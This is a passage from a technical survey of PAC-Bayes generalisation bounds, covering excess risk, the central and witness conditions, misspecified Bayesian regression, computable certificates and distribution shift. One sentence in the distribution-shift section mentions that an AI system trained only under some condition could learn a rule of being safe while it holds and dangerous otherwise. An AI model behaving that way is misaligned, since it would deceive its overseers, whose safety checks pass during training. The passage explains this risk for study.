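E_S E_{θ∼ρ}[ A_η(θ) ] ≤ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] − r(θ*) + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn) ].

The expression in brackets on the right is the information complexity. The Gibbs posterior with λ = ηn minimises it. With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, the expected information complexity of this posterior is at most (log M)/(ηn). A high-probability version of the bound adds log(1/ε)/(ηn).

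The difficulty is on the left side. By Jensen's inequality, the annealed excess risk is never larger than the true excess risk, and it can be negative. Suppose each hypothesis says that labels are Gaussian with mean m and variance s², while the true labels are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The excess risk of a hypothesis is m²/(2s²), and a short calculation gives

A_η = ( 1 − ησ²/s² ) · m²/(2s²).

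If s² = 1 and σ² = 4, the annealed excess risk at η = 1 is −3 times the true excess risk, so an upper bound on it does not limit the true excess risk. At η = 1/8, the annealed excess risk is half the true excess risk, so twice the information complexity is a valid upper bound on the true excess risk.

### The central condition

The central condition ensures that the annealed excess risk is not negative. It holds with constant η̄ > 0 if every hypothesis satisfies

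E[ exp( −η̄( ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*) ) ) ] ≤ 1.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the loss of θ* exceeds that of θ by at least a on one example is then at most exp(−η̄a). In the Gaussian example, the condition holds exactly when η̄ ≤ s²/σ², and this ratio is 1/4 for the numbers above. If the labels are less noisy than the model assumes, η̄ can exceed 1.

Under log loss, a correct model always satisfies the condition with η̄ = 1. The expectation is then E[p_θ/p], which is the integral of p_θ wherever p is positive, so it is at most 1. A misspecified model also satisfies the condition with η̄ = 1 if its set of densities is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Gaussian models are not convex, since a mixture of two Gaussians can have two peaks.

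Wang and Yang's exponential-moment condition implies the central condition for any η̄ up to the smaller of 2/L and 1/(2b), in their notation. It restricts both tails of the relative loss, while the central condition restricts only one.

On its own, the central condition gives a bound on a version of the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two densities overlap and is always finite, but not on excess risk. For example, if a fair coin is tossed ten times and every toss is tails, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives heads probability zero, and its excess risk under log loss is infinite. The same happens if every toss is heads, so the excess risk is infinite with probability 1/512, and its expectation is therefore infinite. The expected excess risk is infinite for any number of tosses n, although the expected squared Hellinger distance is of order 1/n.

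### The witness condition

The witness condition limits the other tail. It holds with constants u > 0 and c between 0 and 1 if every hypothesis satisfies

E[ Z · 1{Z ≤ u} ] ≥ c E[Z],

where 1{Z ≤ u} is 1 when Z ≤ u and 0 otherwise. Examples on which the relative loss is at most u must therefore account for at least a fraction c of the excess risk. If relative losses never exceed u, the condition holds with c = 1.

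Grünwald and Mehta give a simple class that violates the witness condition. The best hypothesis θ* always has loss 1. For each positive whole number j, another hypothesis θ_j has loss 2j with probability 1/j and loss 0 otherwise. Its risk is 2, so its excess risk is 1. For large j, however, the expectation on the left of the witness condition is close to −1. With j = 1,000,000 and 10,000 training examples, θ_j has zero training loss in 99% of samples. With infinitely many such hypotheses, some θ_j almost surely has zero training loss, so an empirical risk minimiser chooses a hypothesis with excess risk 1 however large the sample is.

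This class violates the central condition too, because the loss of θ_j is usually 1 lower than that of θ*. The coin example violates only the witness condition. For any fixed u, a hypothesis that gives heads a small enough probability has a loss above u on heads and a lower loss than the fair coin on tails.

When both conditions hold, the annealed excess risk controls the true one. For η below η̄, the Gibbs posterior satisfies

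expected excess risk ≤ c_u × expected information complexity, where c_u = (ηu + 1) / ( c(1 − η/η̄) ).

With probability at least 1 − ε, the excess risk is at most c_u times the sum of the information complexity and log(1/ε)/(ηn). The factor c_u becomes very large if η is too close to η̄, and the KL term becomes very large if η is too small.

Suppose the coin's possible probabilities of heads are 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, with a uniform prior. The relative loss is then at most log 50 ≈ 3.9. With η = 1/2, c_u is about 5.9, so after 10,000 tosses the expected excess risk is at most

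5.9 × (log 99)/5,000 ≈ 0.0054.

### Intermediate rates

Many problems satisfy the central condition only with some slack δ > 0, so that E[exp(−ηZ)] ≤ exp(ηδ). Reducing the slack may require a smaller η. Suppose that η can be as large as a constant times δ^(1−β), for some β between 0 and 1. If the witness condition also holds, the excess-risk bound becomes a constant times

information complexity + δ.

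For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the information complexity is of order 1/(ηn), up to logarithms. Substituting η = δ^(1−β) and making the two terms equal gives δ^(2−β) = 1/n, so the rate is

n^(−1/(2−β)), with η of order n^(−(1−β)/(2−β)).

For bounded relative losses, this version of the central condition is equivalent, up to constants, to the weaker Bernstein condition with κ = 1/β. The rate matches the one found earlier. In the threshold example, where β = 1/2, η should shrink like n^(−1/3).

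### Heavy-tailed losses

The central condition fails under squared error if the labels have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme label falls only polynomially with its size. The difference ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ) is linear in the label, so its exponential has infinite expectation whenever the two predictions differ, and the condition fails even with slack. Wang and Yang's condition also excludes this case.

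Grünwald and Mehta instead compare hypotheses with an artificial target that is slightly better than θ*. For a distribution Q over hypotheses, the mix loss is

−(1/η) log E_{θ∼Q}[ exp(−ηℓ(θ)) ].

The generalised reversed information projection, or GRIP, is the mix loss with the smallest expected value over all Q. There may be no real predictor with this loss, but every hypothesis satisfies the central condition relative to it. The GRIP's expected value is at most R*, since Q may put all its weight on θ*. If it is within δ of R*, the proof gives a bound of the same form as before, with δ as the added term. This bound holds only in expectation. It also covers empirical risk minimisation, which is known to have large deviations when losses have heavy tails.

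The witness condition is easier to satisfy. Assume that predictions lie between −b and b, that E[Y²|X] never exceeds V, and that averaging the predictions of several hypotheses cannot beat θ*. Then squared error satisfies the Bernstein condition with K = 8(√V + b)², even if the labels have heavy tails. The witness condition follows because

E[ Z · 1{Z > u} ] ≤ E[Z²]/u ≤ (K/u)( R(θ) − R* ),

so u = 2K gives c = 1/2.

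If E|Y|^s is also finite for some s ≥ 2, the rate is n^(−s/(s+2)), up to logarithms, for classes of limited complexity. This is 1/√n for s = 2 and n^(−2/3) for s = 4, and it approaches 1/n as s grows. The analysis can probably be improved, since a more complicated randomised algorithm by Audibert achieves 1/n under the same assumptions. Grünwald and Mehta do not know whether empirical risk minimisation and Gibbs posteriors can match that rate.

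A rate of about 1/√n is possible under much weaker assumptions. This requires non-negative losses, a finite second moment for the loss of θ*, and a version of the witness condition in which u may grow with the excess risk. The learning rate must shrink like 1/√n. The result even covers classes with unbounded excess risk.

### Ordinary Bayes in a misspecified regression

The theory requires η to be below η̄, and η̄ may be below 1 when the model is misspecified. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) tested whether this matters in an ordinary regression problem.

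They simulated data with 50 independent standard Gaussian features, of which only the first four affected the label:

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

In the control experiment, the noise was Gaussian with variance 1/40, as the model assumed. In the other experiment, each example depended on a fair coin toss. On heads, all features and the label were exactly zero. On tails, the example came from the formula above, but with noise variance 1/20. The learner used linear models with the first p features, for p from 0 to 50, and a prior over p that favoured small models. All of these models assume that the noise variance is the same for every input, which is false in the second experiment. The best hypothesis is the same in both experiments and has the correct four coefficients and a variance of 1/40.

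Ordinary Bayes did very well in the control. In the misspecified experiment, averaged over 30 runs, it favoured models with far too many features, predicted poorly under squared error and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and much later with 100 features than with 50. With a smaller η, chosen from the data, the learner soon found the right number of features. It needed about twice as many examples as in the control to reach the same squared error, as expected when half the examples carry almost no information.

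The zero examples lie exactly on the true regression line, but they reduce the average noise variance to 1/40, half the variance at the informative examples. With the model's variance fixed at 1/40, the earlier Gaussian calculation shows that the central condition holds exactly when η ≤ 1/2. Setting η = 1/2 weights the squared errors as if the variance were 1/20, the true value at the informative examples. In a simpler version with polynomial features and 100 examples, the data-driven method chose η ≈ 0.4.

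Ordinary Bayes can do badly here, although a theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that its averaged density predicts almost as well under log loss as the best hypothesis, even if the model is wrong. The averaged density is a mixture that lies outside the model. Its variance can be small at the zero examples and larger elsewhere, which no single hypothesis allows. In one run, the mixture had lower total log loss than the best hypothesis until about 100 examples. By about 90 examples, a lead as large as the mixture's would have had probability below e^(−30) if the prior and model had been right. But the individual hypotheses in the posterior had very high log loss, and a PAC-Bayes excess-risk bound controls the average of their losses.

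The simulations do not prove that ordinary Bayes would fail forever with infinitely many features, although Grünwald and Langford had proved such a result for a more artificial classification problem. The data were also chosen to cause these problems, but the same problems appeared on a smaller scale when the zero examples had a little variance of their own.

### Choosing η from the data

Grünwald and van Ommen chose η with a method called SafeBayes. For each η on a grid from 1 down to 1/256, it fits a posterior to the first i − 1 examples and records the log loss on example i, averaged over the posterior's hypotheses. It then chooses the η with the smallest total over all i. A standard Bayesian choice of η would instead use the log loss of the averaged density, and so reward the mixing that caused the problem. In a version of the experiment with all 50 features always included, this choice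 performed very badly.

In a longer version of the same paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) also tested other common methods. Choosing the number of features by cross-validation or by the information criteria AIC and BIC led to severe problems on the same data. Choosing η by cross-validation worked well with squared error but not with log loss. Ordinary Bayes did work when the learner fixed the noise variance well above 1/40, which has much the same effect as lowering η.

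A smaller learning rate η can help even when the model is correct. In the control experiment with all 50 features, SafeBayes had lower squared error than ordinary Bayes because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. But according to the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, some problems caused by misspecification remain at any learning rate.

The theory for SafeBayes is also incomplete. Grünwald proved in 2012 that the algorithm finds a suitable η when the ratios between the model's densities are bounded. This condition excludes Gaussian regression with unrestricted coefficients, and Grünwald and Mehta leave the extension to unbounded losses as an open problem.

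## Estimating excess risk from data

A certificate bounds a posterior's risk from above. To bound the excess risk, the learner also needs a lower bound on R*, which the training data can provide.

### A computable bound at the slow rate

The best hypothesis θ* does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. With probability at least 1 − ε, its empirical risk is at most R* + C√(log(1/ε)/(2n)). The smallest empirical risk in the class is never larger than r(θ*), and therefore

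R* ≥ min_θ r(θ) − C √( log(1/ε)/(2n) ).

The learner can compute the right side without knowing which hypothesis is θ*. Using this and Catoni's simple bound, each with failure probability ε/2, gives for all posteriors at once

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R* ≤ E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] − min_θ r(θ) + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/ε) )/λ + C √( log(2/ε)/(2n) ).

For an empirical risk minimiser, the two training losses cancel. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap bound contributes 0.023 and the lower bound on R* contributes 0.014, so the excess risk is at most 0.037.

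For other posteriors, the bound depends on the data. In the earlier example, where 999 of the classifiers are coin flips and the learner keeps the uniform prior, the average training error is about 0.5 and the smallest is about 0.2, so the upper bound on excess risk is about 0.33. The same inequalities applied in the opposite direction give a lower bound of 0.26. The smallest training error in the class is evidence that a better classifier exists, which could not be inferred from the average of 0.5 alone.

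This method fails when the class can fit any labels. The smallest empirical risk is then zero, so the lower bound on R* is negative, which is useless because R* cannot be negative. The bound on excess risk is therefore no better than a bound on the risk itself. The patched classifier from the earlier example has zero excess risk, but no valid certificate of this kind can be below its risk of 0.2. Large neural networks that can fit corrupted labels have the same problem.

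The lower bound on R* gradually loosens as the class grows. In least squares with d features and n examples, the smallest empirical risk is on average σ²(1 − d/n), while the best risk is σ². With half as many features as examples, this estimate of R* is therefore half the true value on average. Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the estimate. For example, if we know that noise flips 20% of the labels, then R* is at least 0.2, so a risk certificate of 0.222 implies an excess risk of at most 0.022.

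### Comparing hypotheses on the same examples

Even for a small class, the 0.014 term shrinks only at the rate 1/√n. Bounding relative losses instead, as the fast-rate theorem does, avoids this term. According to Catoni, Jean-Yves Audibert began the PAC-Bayes study of such relative bounds in a 2004 dissertation.

Take the 0-1 loss, and let m(θ, θ′) be the fraction of training examples on which exactly one of θ and θ′ errs. The relative loss Z is then −1, 0 or 1, and for any a > 0

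1 − tanh(a) Z = exp( −aZ − log cosh(a) Z² ).

Multiplying this over the n examples and taking expectations gives (1 − tanh(a)(R(θ) − R*))^n. The exponent contains the observed squares of Z, whereas Bernstein's inequality contains their expected value, which the learner does not know. With a uniform prior over M hypotheses, the usual PAC-Bayes steps then show that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the empirical risk minimiser θ̂ satisfies

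tanh(a) ( R(θ̂) − R* ) ≤ a( r(θ̂) − r(θ*) ) + log cosh(a) m(θ̂, θ*) + log(M/ε)/n.

The right side still contains θ*. But θ* is some member of the class, so the learner can take the worst case over all members:

R(θ̂) − R* ≤ (1/tanh(a)) [ max_θ { log cosh(a) m(θ̂, θ) − a( r(θ) − r(θ̂) ) } + log(M/ε)/n ].

Everything on the right is now computable. The maximum is at least zero, because θ = θ̂ gives zero. For a = 1/2, it equals zero if every competitor's training error exceeds that of θ̂ by at least 0.24 m(θ̂, θ).

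In the difficult version of the example, each of the other 999 classifiers disagrees with θ* on 1.2% of inputs. Its training error is typically higher by 0.0072, while 0.24 × 0.012 is only 0.0029. On nearly all samples the maximum is therefore zero, and the certificate is

log(20,000)/(0.462 × 10,000) ≈ 0.0021.

The slow-rate certificate was 0.037. The fast-rate theorem gave 0.0066, but a learner can use that as a certificate only if they know the Bernstein constant K. To estimate excess risk from data, the learner needs no information about the noise, because they can use the sample to estimate how often the classifiers disagree and how much worse the competitors do.

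The bound is also loose when two classifiers have nearly equal risk. Suppose two constant classifiers disagree on every input and 50.5% of the labels are 1. The excess risk is then at most 0.01, but the certificate is about 0.25 for a = 1/2 and 0.017 for the best value, a ≈ 0.027. The learner must choose a in advance or divide ε among several values.

Catoni's full versions also localise the complexity term, but they still involve a maximum over the class. This maximum can be hard to compute in a continuous class, and Catoni warns that it may be "unsafe" for very complex models. If θ̂ makes no training errors, then m(θ̂, θ) = r(θ) and the maximum is zero. Only the complexity term is left, and it would bound the risk itself equally well, so a class that fits any labels is still a problem.

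Catoni could not prove that these computable bounds always shrink as fast as the corresponding oracle inequalities. The computable bounds have the same general form as the oracle inequalities, but use the empirical distribution of the sample in place of the true distribution. A computable bound can therefore be of a larger order only if learning from data resampled from the training set is harder to bound than the original problem. Catoni considers this a good sign for most practical cases.

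### Effective temperature

To avoid the maximum over the class, Catoni compares a posterior with the localised prior π_β instead of with θ*. As β increases, the average risk under π_β falls continuously from the largest risk in the class towards the smallest. For any posterior ρ there is therefore a value T(ρ) such that

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] = E_{θ∼π_β}[R(θ)] for β = 1/T(ρ).

Catoni calls T(ρ) the effective temperature of ρ. A lower positive temperature means a lower risk.

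The learner can bound this temperature from the data. Catoni derived an upper bound on the difference between the average risks under ρ and π_β that uses only training errors, observed disagreements and averages under Gibbs posteriors. If the bound is zero or negative for some β, then the average risk under ρ is at most that under π_β. Let β̂(ρ) be the largest such β. With probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ has an effective temperature of at most 1/β̂(ρ).

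The temperature alone does not determine the excess risk, because the average risk under π_β remains unknown. Suppose that the prior is uniform over the 1,000 classifiers and β̂ = 100. If the other 999 are coin flips, the average excess risk under π_β is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If each of them is 0.0072 worse than θ*, the average is about 0.0072. A learner who knows Catoni's dimension d can guarantee that the excess risk is at most d/β̂.

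Even without that conversion, the temperature is useful for choosing the inverse temperature λ of a Gibbs posterior. The learner computes β̂ for a grid of values of λ and keeps the posterior with the largest. Catoni proved that this works under a margin condition with exponent κ, if β times the average excess risk under π_β tends to a limit d. For large n, the excess risk of the chosen posterior is then of order

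(d/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)),

up to terms in log log n. This power of n is the minimax optimal one, and the learner reaches it without knowing d, κ or the constant in the margin condition. The result gives no numerical bound on the excess risk, because the constants are unspecified and d is unknown.

Effective temperature does not help much in choosing between nested models, where a single localised prior works badly. For this problem, Catoni bounds the difference in risk between two posteriors directly. The learner knows both posteriors, so it can compute the bound, and a negative value proves that the first has lower risk than the second. The learner can also add up bounds along a chain of intermediate posteriors, which may prove an improvement that the direct comparison misses. Once the learner moves to the posterior with the smallest chained bound, no second move can give a further provable improvement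 by this method, though the final posterior may still be far from θ*.

### Local complexity and conditional mutual information

Another approach to fast bounds for empirical risk minimisers uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses in a class can correlate with random signs attached to the training examples. Local versions consider only hypotheses whose predictions on the sample are close to those of the minimiser. In 2005 Peter Bartlett, Olivier Bousquet and Shahar Mendelson showed how to bound excess risk with a local complexity calculated from the data. The constants in the bound depend on the Bernstein constant. The learner can calculate it from the range of the predictions and labels for squared error on a convex class, but not for classification with unknown label noise.

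Information-theoretic bounds start instead from n pairs of independent examples. A fair coin flip determines which example in each pair is used for training. Conditional mutual information measures how much the trained predictor reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It is at most n log 2, so it stays finite even for deterministic algorithms, for which ordinary mutual information can be infinite.

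The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, cite an earlier result that for VC dimension d the predictions on the 2n inputs reveal at most

max{ (d + 1) log 2, d log(2en/d) }

about the coins. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is about 86, compared with a maximum possible value of 6,931. The learner can compute this limit, but it gives a bound of only 0.26 on the expected gap. The actual information may be much smaller, but it depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

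In 2021 Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou combined this construction with PAC-Bayes bounds by allowing the prior to depend on all 2n examples. This gave non-trivial bounds for general classes of finite VC dimension, and rates faster than 1/√n under a Bernstein condition. Futami and Fujisawa proved a related result for data that arrive in sequence. Under a Bernstein condition, their excess-risk bound depends linearly on the information instead of on its square root. The bound also contains the Bernstein constant and the training loss relative to the best hypothesis. The learner doesn't know these quantities or the information terms, so the bound can explain a fast rate but is not a certificate.

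### Excess over a known predictor

Comparing a posterior with a known reference predictor h₀ is much easier than comparing it with θ*. Suppose h₀ has risk 0.23, the posterior has risk 0.21 and θ* has risk 0.20. The posterior's excess over h₀ is −0.02, but its excess risk is 0.01. The two differ by R(h₀) − R*, which the learner does not know. A posterior that makes the same predictions as h₀ has zero excess over it, however bad h₀ is.

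Reference predictors are still useful for certifying risk, because

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] = ( E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R(h₀) ) + R(h₀).

If the posterior and h₀ usually err on the same examples, the difference in brackets has low variance and is easy to estimate. The last term involves only one fixed predictor, so we can bound it without a KL divergence by using data that h₀ was not trained on.

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, developed this idea without reserving any examples solely for the reference. They train one reference predictor on each half of the sample and evaluate it on the other half. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap is

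√( V · KL₁₂/n ) + KL₁₂/n + √( V′/n ).

Here KL₁₂ is the sum of the posterior's divergences from two distributions, each trained on one half of the data. V is the average squared difference between the posterior's loss and the reference's loss on the same example, and V′ is the average squared loss of the references. The learner can compute all three.

Most earlier bounds have the posterior's training error in place of V. Suppose the training error is 0.2, the posterior and the references differ in loss on 1% of examples, and the divergence is 50 with n = 10,000. Ignoring constants, using V instead reduces the main term from √(0.2 × 50/10,000) ≈ 0.032 to √(0.01 × 50/10,000) ≈ 0.007. The term √(V′/n) adds about 0.004. This term still shrinks at the slow rate, as any bound on the gap must when labels are noisy, but it does not grow with the complexity of the model.

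The bound relies on an inequality for random variables X that never exceed b. For 0 < η < 1/b,

E[ exp( η(E[X] − X) − ηcX² ) ] ≤ 1, where c = ( −log(1 − ηb) − ηb )/(ηb²).

The name "un-expected Bernstein" refers to the X² term, which appears without an expectation and is therefore observable. Catoni's relative bounds use observed squares in a similar way.

Mhammedi and colleagues tested the new bound with logistic regression on eight standard datasets. It was smaller than the Seeger–Maurer bound on six of them. On the largest dataset, with 24,130 training examples and a test error of 0.168, the new bound was 0.195 and the Seeger–Maurer bound was 0.234. On the smallest, with 244 examples, the new bound was worse, at 0.521 compared with 0.411. With so few examples, predictors trained on each half of the data can differ substantially from the one trained on all of it, so V need not be small.

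They also showed that, under a Bernstein condition, the part of the bound containing V shrinks faster than 1/√n if the posterior and both references have small excess risk. Small excess risk therefore tightens the computable bound on the gap, but a small V does not prove that the excess risk is small, because the posterior and the references could all be equally far from θ*.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

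The usual bound for a prior trained on part of the data treats a prior trained on ten examples in the same way as one trained on ten thousand. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to retain the information about how good the prior is. They compare each posterior π_t with a scaled-down version of the previous one:

E_{θ∼π_t}[R(θ)] = ( E_{θ∼π_t}[R(θ)] − γ E_{θ∼π_{t−1}}[R(θ)] ) + γ E_{θ∼π_{t−1}}[R(θ)].

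The last term is again the risk of a posterior, so the learner can bound it in the same way. If B_t is the bound on the risk of π_t, and D_t is the bound on the difference in brackets, then

B_t = D_t + γ B_{t−1}.

The learner divides the sample into T parts and trains π_t on the first t. It then evaluates D_t on parts t to T, with π_{t−1} as the prior. Part t is therefore used for both training and evaluation, and the bound for the first posterior uses the whole sample. The factor γ may depend on the first t − 1 parts but not on later ones.

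A value of γ below 1 reduces the influence of early bounds. With γ = 1/2 and eight steps, the first bound has a weight of only 1/128 in the last. But the difference in brackets is then no longer close to zero, even when the two posteriors are equally good.

With the 0-1 loss, this difference is −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1 on each example. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the basic kl bound cannot exploit the small variance of such differences, so the benefit of using them is lost. Wu and colleagues instead write the difference as a weighted sum of three binary variables and apply the kl bound to each one.

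They compared the methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each has 60,000 training images. The recursive method used γ = 1/2 throughout, with small early parts and 30,000 images in the last part.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed without data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
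| Prior trained on half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Trained prior and reference predictor | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two steps, the final bound still includes half of the loose first bound, and the certificate is worse than with a single reference predictor. With eight steps, both the certificate and the test error are the best in the comparison. In the eight-step run on MNIST, the bound fell from 0.612 after the first step to 0.158 after the last. The final value is the sum of 0.074 for the difference and half of the previous step's bound of 0.166. These networks are much less accurate than those used for the earlier MNIST certificate of 0.0279, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing methods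 within this experiment.

The recursive certificate bounds the risk of the final posterior. It does not bound excess risk over θ*, because every comparison is with an earlier posterior.

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the recursion to general bounded losses and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The researchers ran pretrained policies on simulated movement tasks, recorded the total rewards, and thinned the records to obtain approximately independent data. They then trained randomised neural networks on successive parts of these data and bounded the networks' risk recursively. As in image classification, the certificates became considerably tighter with more recursion steps. They were also tighter for more skilled policies.

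## Which guarantee answers which question

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists three practical roles for generalisation theory, taken from Kenji Kawaguchi and co-authors. The theory can guarantee a predictor's risk, guarantee its generalisation gap, or guide the choice of a model. The right bound depends on which of these someone needs.

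### Promising an error rate

A supplier who wants to promise that a finished predictor will err on at most a given share of new examples needs an upper bound on the predictor's risk. Excess risk does not matter to the customer, because errors do the same harm whether they come from noisy labels, a poor class of predictors or a poor choice within that class.

The simplest bound comes from a test set. Suppose a classifier errs on 2,000 of 10,000 examples not used in training. The number of test errors has a binomial distribution, so the 95% bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of 2,000 or fewer errors is at least 0.05. This bound is about 0.207, compared with 0.212 from Hoeffding's inequality. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that no concentration inequality can give a smaller bound from the average test loss.

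With the same error on 10,000 training examples, Catoni's simple bound gave 0.222 for a classifier chosen from 1,000 classifiers. The test bound is tighter because it has no term for that choice, but it needs 10,000 additional examples. A learner with only 10,000 examples in total could test on half of them and still get a bound of about 0.21.

Holding out test data makes the predictor worse because it leaves fewer examples for training. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35% of their data for testing. This raises excess risk by 11 to 54% if it shrinks like 1/n, and by 5 to 24% if it shrinks at the slow rate of 1/√n. For the 1,000 classifiers with 20% label noise, holding out half of the data doubles the fast-rate bound on expected excess risk from 0.0046 to 0.0092. The increase is modest when examples are plentiful, but can be serious when labels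 are expensive and the model is complex. Retraining on all the data after the test reverses the increase, but the test bound does not cover the retrained predictor.

The guarantee from a test set also weakens with reuse. A learner who uses the same 10,000 examples to pick the best of 100 finished models must divide the failure probability by 100, which raises the bound from 0.207 to about 0.213. This correction is valid only if the list of models is fixed before the test, so it does not cover someone who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its test results.

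Training-data certificates remain useful when no examples can be set aside for testing, but their tightness depends on the formula used. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares certificates for language models that grade answers. A generalised form of Catoni's bound was the tightest. On average, Hoeffding-type bounds were looser by about 0.015, and two other bounds by about 0.069.

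### More data or a larger class

Suppose a classifier has a risk of 0.22 and its developers want to reduce it. The same figure is compatible with very different problems:

| Excess risk | Approximation error | Bayes risk | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0 | 0.200 | more data |
| 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.200 | a larger class |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.218 | neither |

A bound on excess risk can identify the first of these cases, but no bound on the risk or the gap can tell them apart. If one of the computable bounds limits the excess risk to 0.002, more data cannot bring the risk below 0.218, and the developers should look for another way to reduce it.

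Separating the other two requires information about the noise. One way to get it is to have two people label the same inputs. If each label is independently wrong with probability p, the two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A disagreement rate of 0.32 then implies p = 0.2, which leaves 0.018 for approximation error. People who tend to make the same mistakes disagree less often, so this method can understate the noise.

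The developers can also train a predictor from a larger class and compare the two predictors on the same test examples. If the predictors disagree on 3% of inputs, the standard error of the difference in risk is at most √(0.03/10,000) ≈ 0.0017, less than half that of either test error alone. A risk clearly below 0.218 would show that the old class was too small. A higher risk would not rule this out, because the larger class might contain a hypothesis with risk 0.20 and still produce a predictor with risk 0.23 if its excess risk is 0.03 at this sample size. The larger class would then need more data to beat the smaller one.

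### Choosing a method before the data arrive

Planners can choose a sample size with an oracle inequality, which, unlike a certificate, does not depend on the training data.

Suppose a planner wants an expected excess risk of at most 0.01 from 1,000 classifiers. The slow-rate inequality requires about 34,500 examples, whatever the distribution. If the planner knows that the class contains the optimal classifier and that noise flips 20% of the labels, the fast-rate theorem requires 4,600, or 13,800 if noise flips 40%. For an excess risk of 0.001, the slow-rate requirement rises a hundredfold to 3.45 million, while the fast-rate requirement at 20% noise rises tenfold to 46,000.

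The same assumptions determine the inverse temperature λ. If a planner underestimates the noise, the chosen λ will be too large and the fast-rate guarantee will no longer apply.

Choosing between learning rules takes more care, because a larger upper bound may reflect a weaker proof rather than a worse rule. Showing that a rule is worse requires a lower bound, such as Audibert's for squared error, which covers every rule that outputs a single member of the class. Someone who expects very different hypotheses to perform almost equally well therefore has good reason to average their predictions.

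### Ranking models by their gap

The earlier learner that ignored its data had a gap close to zero, although about half of its predictions were wrong. A network that fits every training label and gets 5% of new examples wrong has a gap of 0.05, so ranking the two by gap would put the worse predictor first.

Bounds on the gap have the same defect. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate it with arithmetic modulo 19. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are

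f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

which predict 0 and 9 at x = 0. The first belongs to the class of lines a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so a bound based on the number of hypotheses gives both the same gap. But if the true function is f₁, the second class will fit most larger samples badly, and if it is f₂, the first will.

Measures more refined than counting do not distinguish good classes from bad ones either. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class can turn a good class into a bad one, yet it leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. Applying the same one-to-one relabelling of hypotheses to both prior and posterior likewise leaves their KL divergence unchanged.

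Excess risk is no better than the generalisation gap for comparing predictors from different classes. A predictor with excess risk 0.001 in a class whose best risk is 0.30 has risk 0.301, which is worse than the 0.15 of a predictor with excess risk 0.05 in a class whose best risk is 0.10. Differences in excess risk equal differences in risk only within a single class. Across classes, it is better to compare the risks directly, preferably using shared test data.

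### When the distribution changes

Every bound so far requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they came from a different distribution, a classifier that disagrees with the correct labels on 5% of training inputs could receive only inputs of that kind after deployment. With 20% label noise, its risk would rise from 0.23 to 0.80.

Excess risk can change just as sharply, because the best hypothesis may change too. Suppose there are two hypotheses. The first errs on every input in a region that contains 10% of the inputs, and the second errs on the remaining 90%. The first has risk 0.1 and no excess risk. If the region instead contains 90% of the inputs, the first hypothesis's risk rises to 0.9 and its excess risk to 0.8.

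If the data distribution changes but no event becomes more than b times as likely, the average of a non-negative loss grows by at most a factor of b. With b = 2, a certificate of 0.222 becomes 0.444. The same factor applies to excess risk if the class contains a hypothesis that is optimal at every input and the label probabilities at each input stay fixed. A bound of 0.0046 then becomes 0.0092, which is still useful.

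Training data alone cannot justify a limit on the change. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. The training photographs may support both that rule and the intended one. They describe a similar problem in AI safety. If some condition held throughout a system's training on safe responses, the training data also fit the rule "safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise".

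### Learnable thresholds with unbounded KL divergence

Even when the distribution stays fixed, KL-based bounds can fail on easy problems. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) gives one of the simplest examples. The inputs are whole numbers, and each hypothesis labels every number up to some threshold as −1 and every larger number as +1. The problem is realisable, meaning that some threshold makes no errors. Any learner that fits the training data has risk at most δ with probability 1 − ε after on the order of log(1/ε)/δ examples, however many possible inputs there are. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for a risk of at most 1/4 with 99% confidence.

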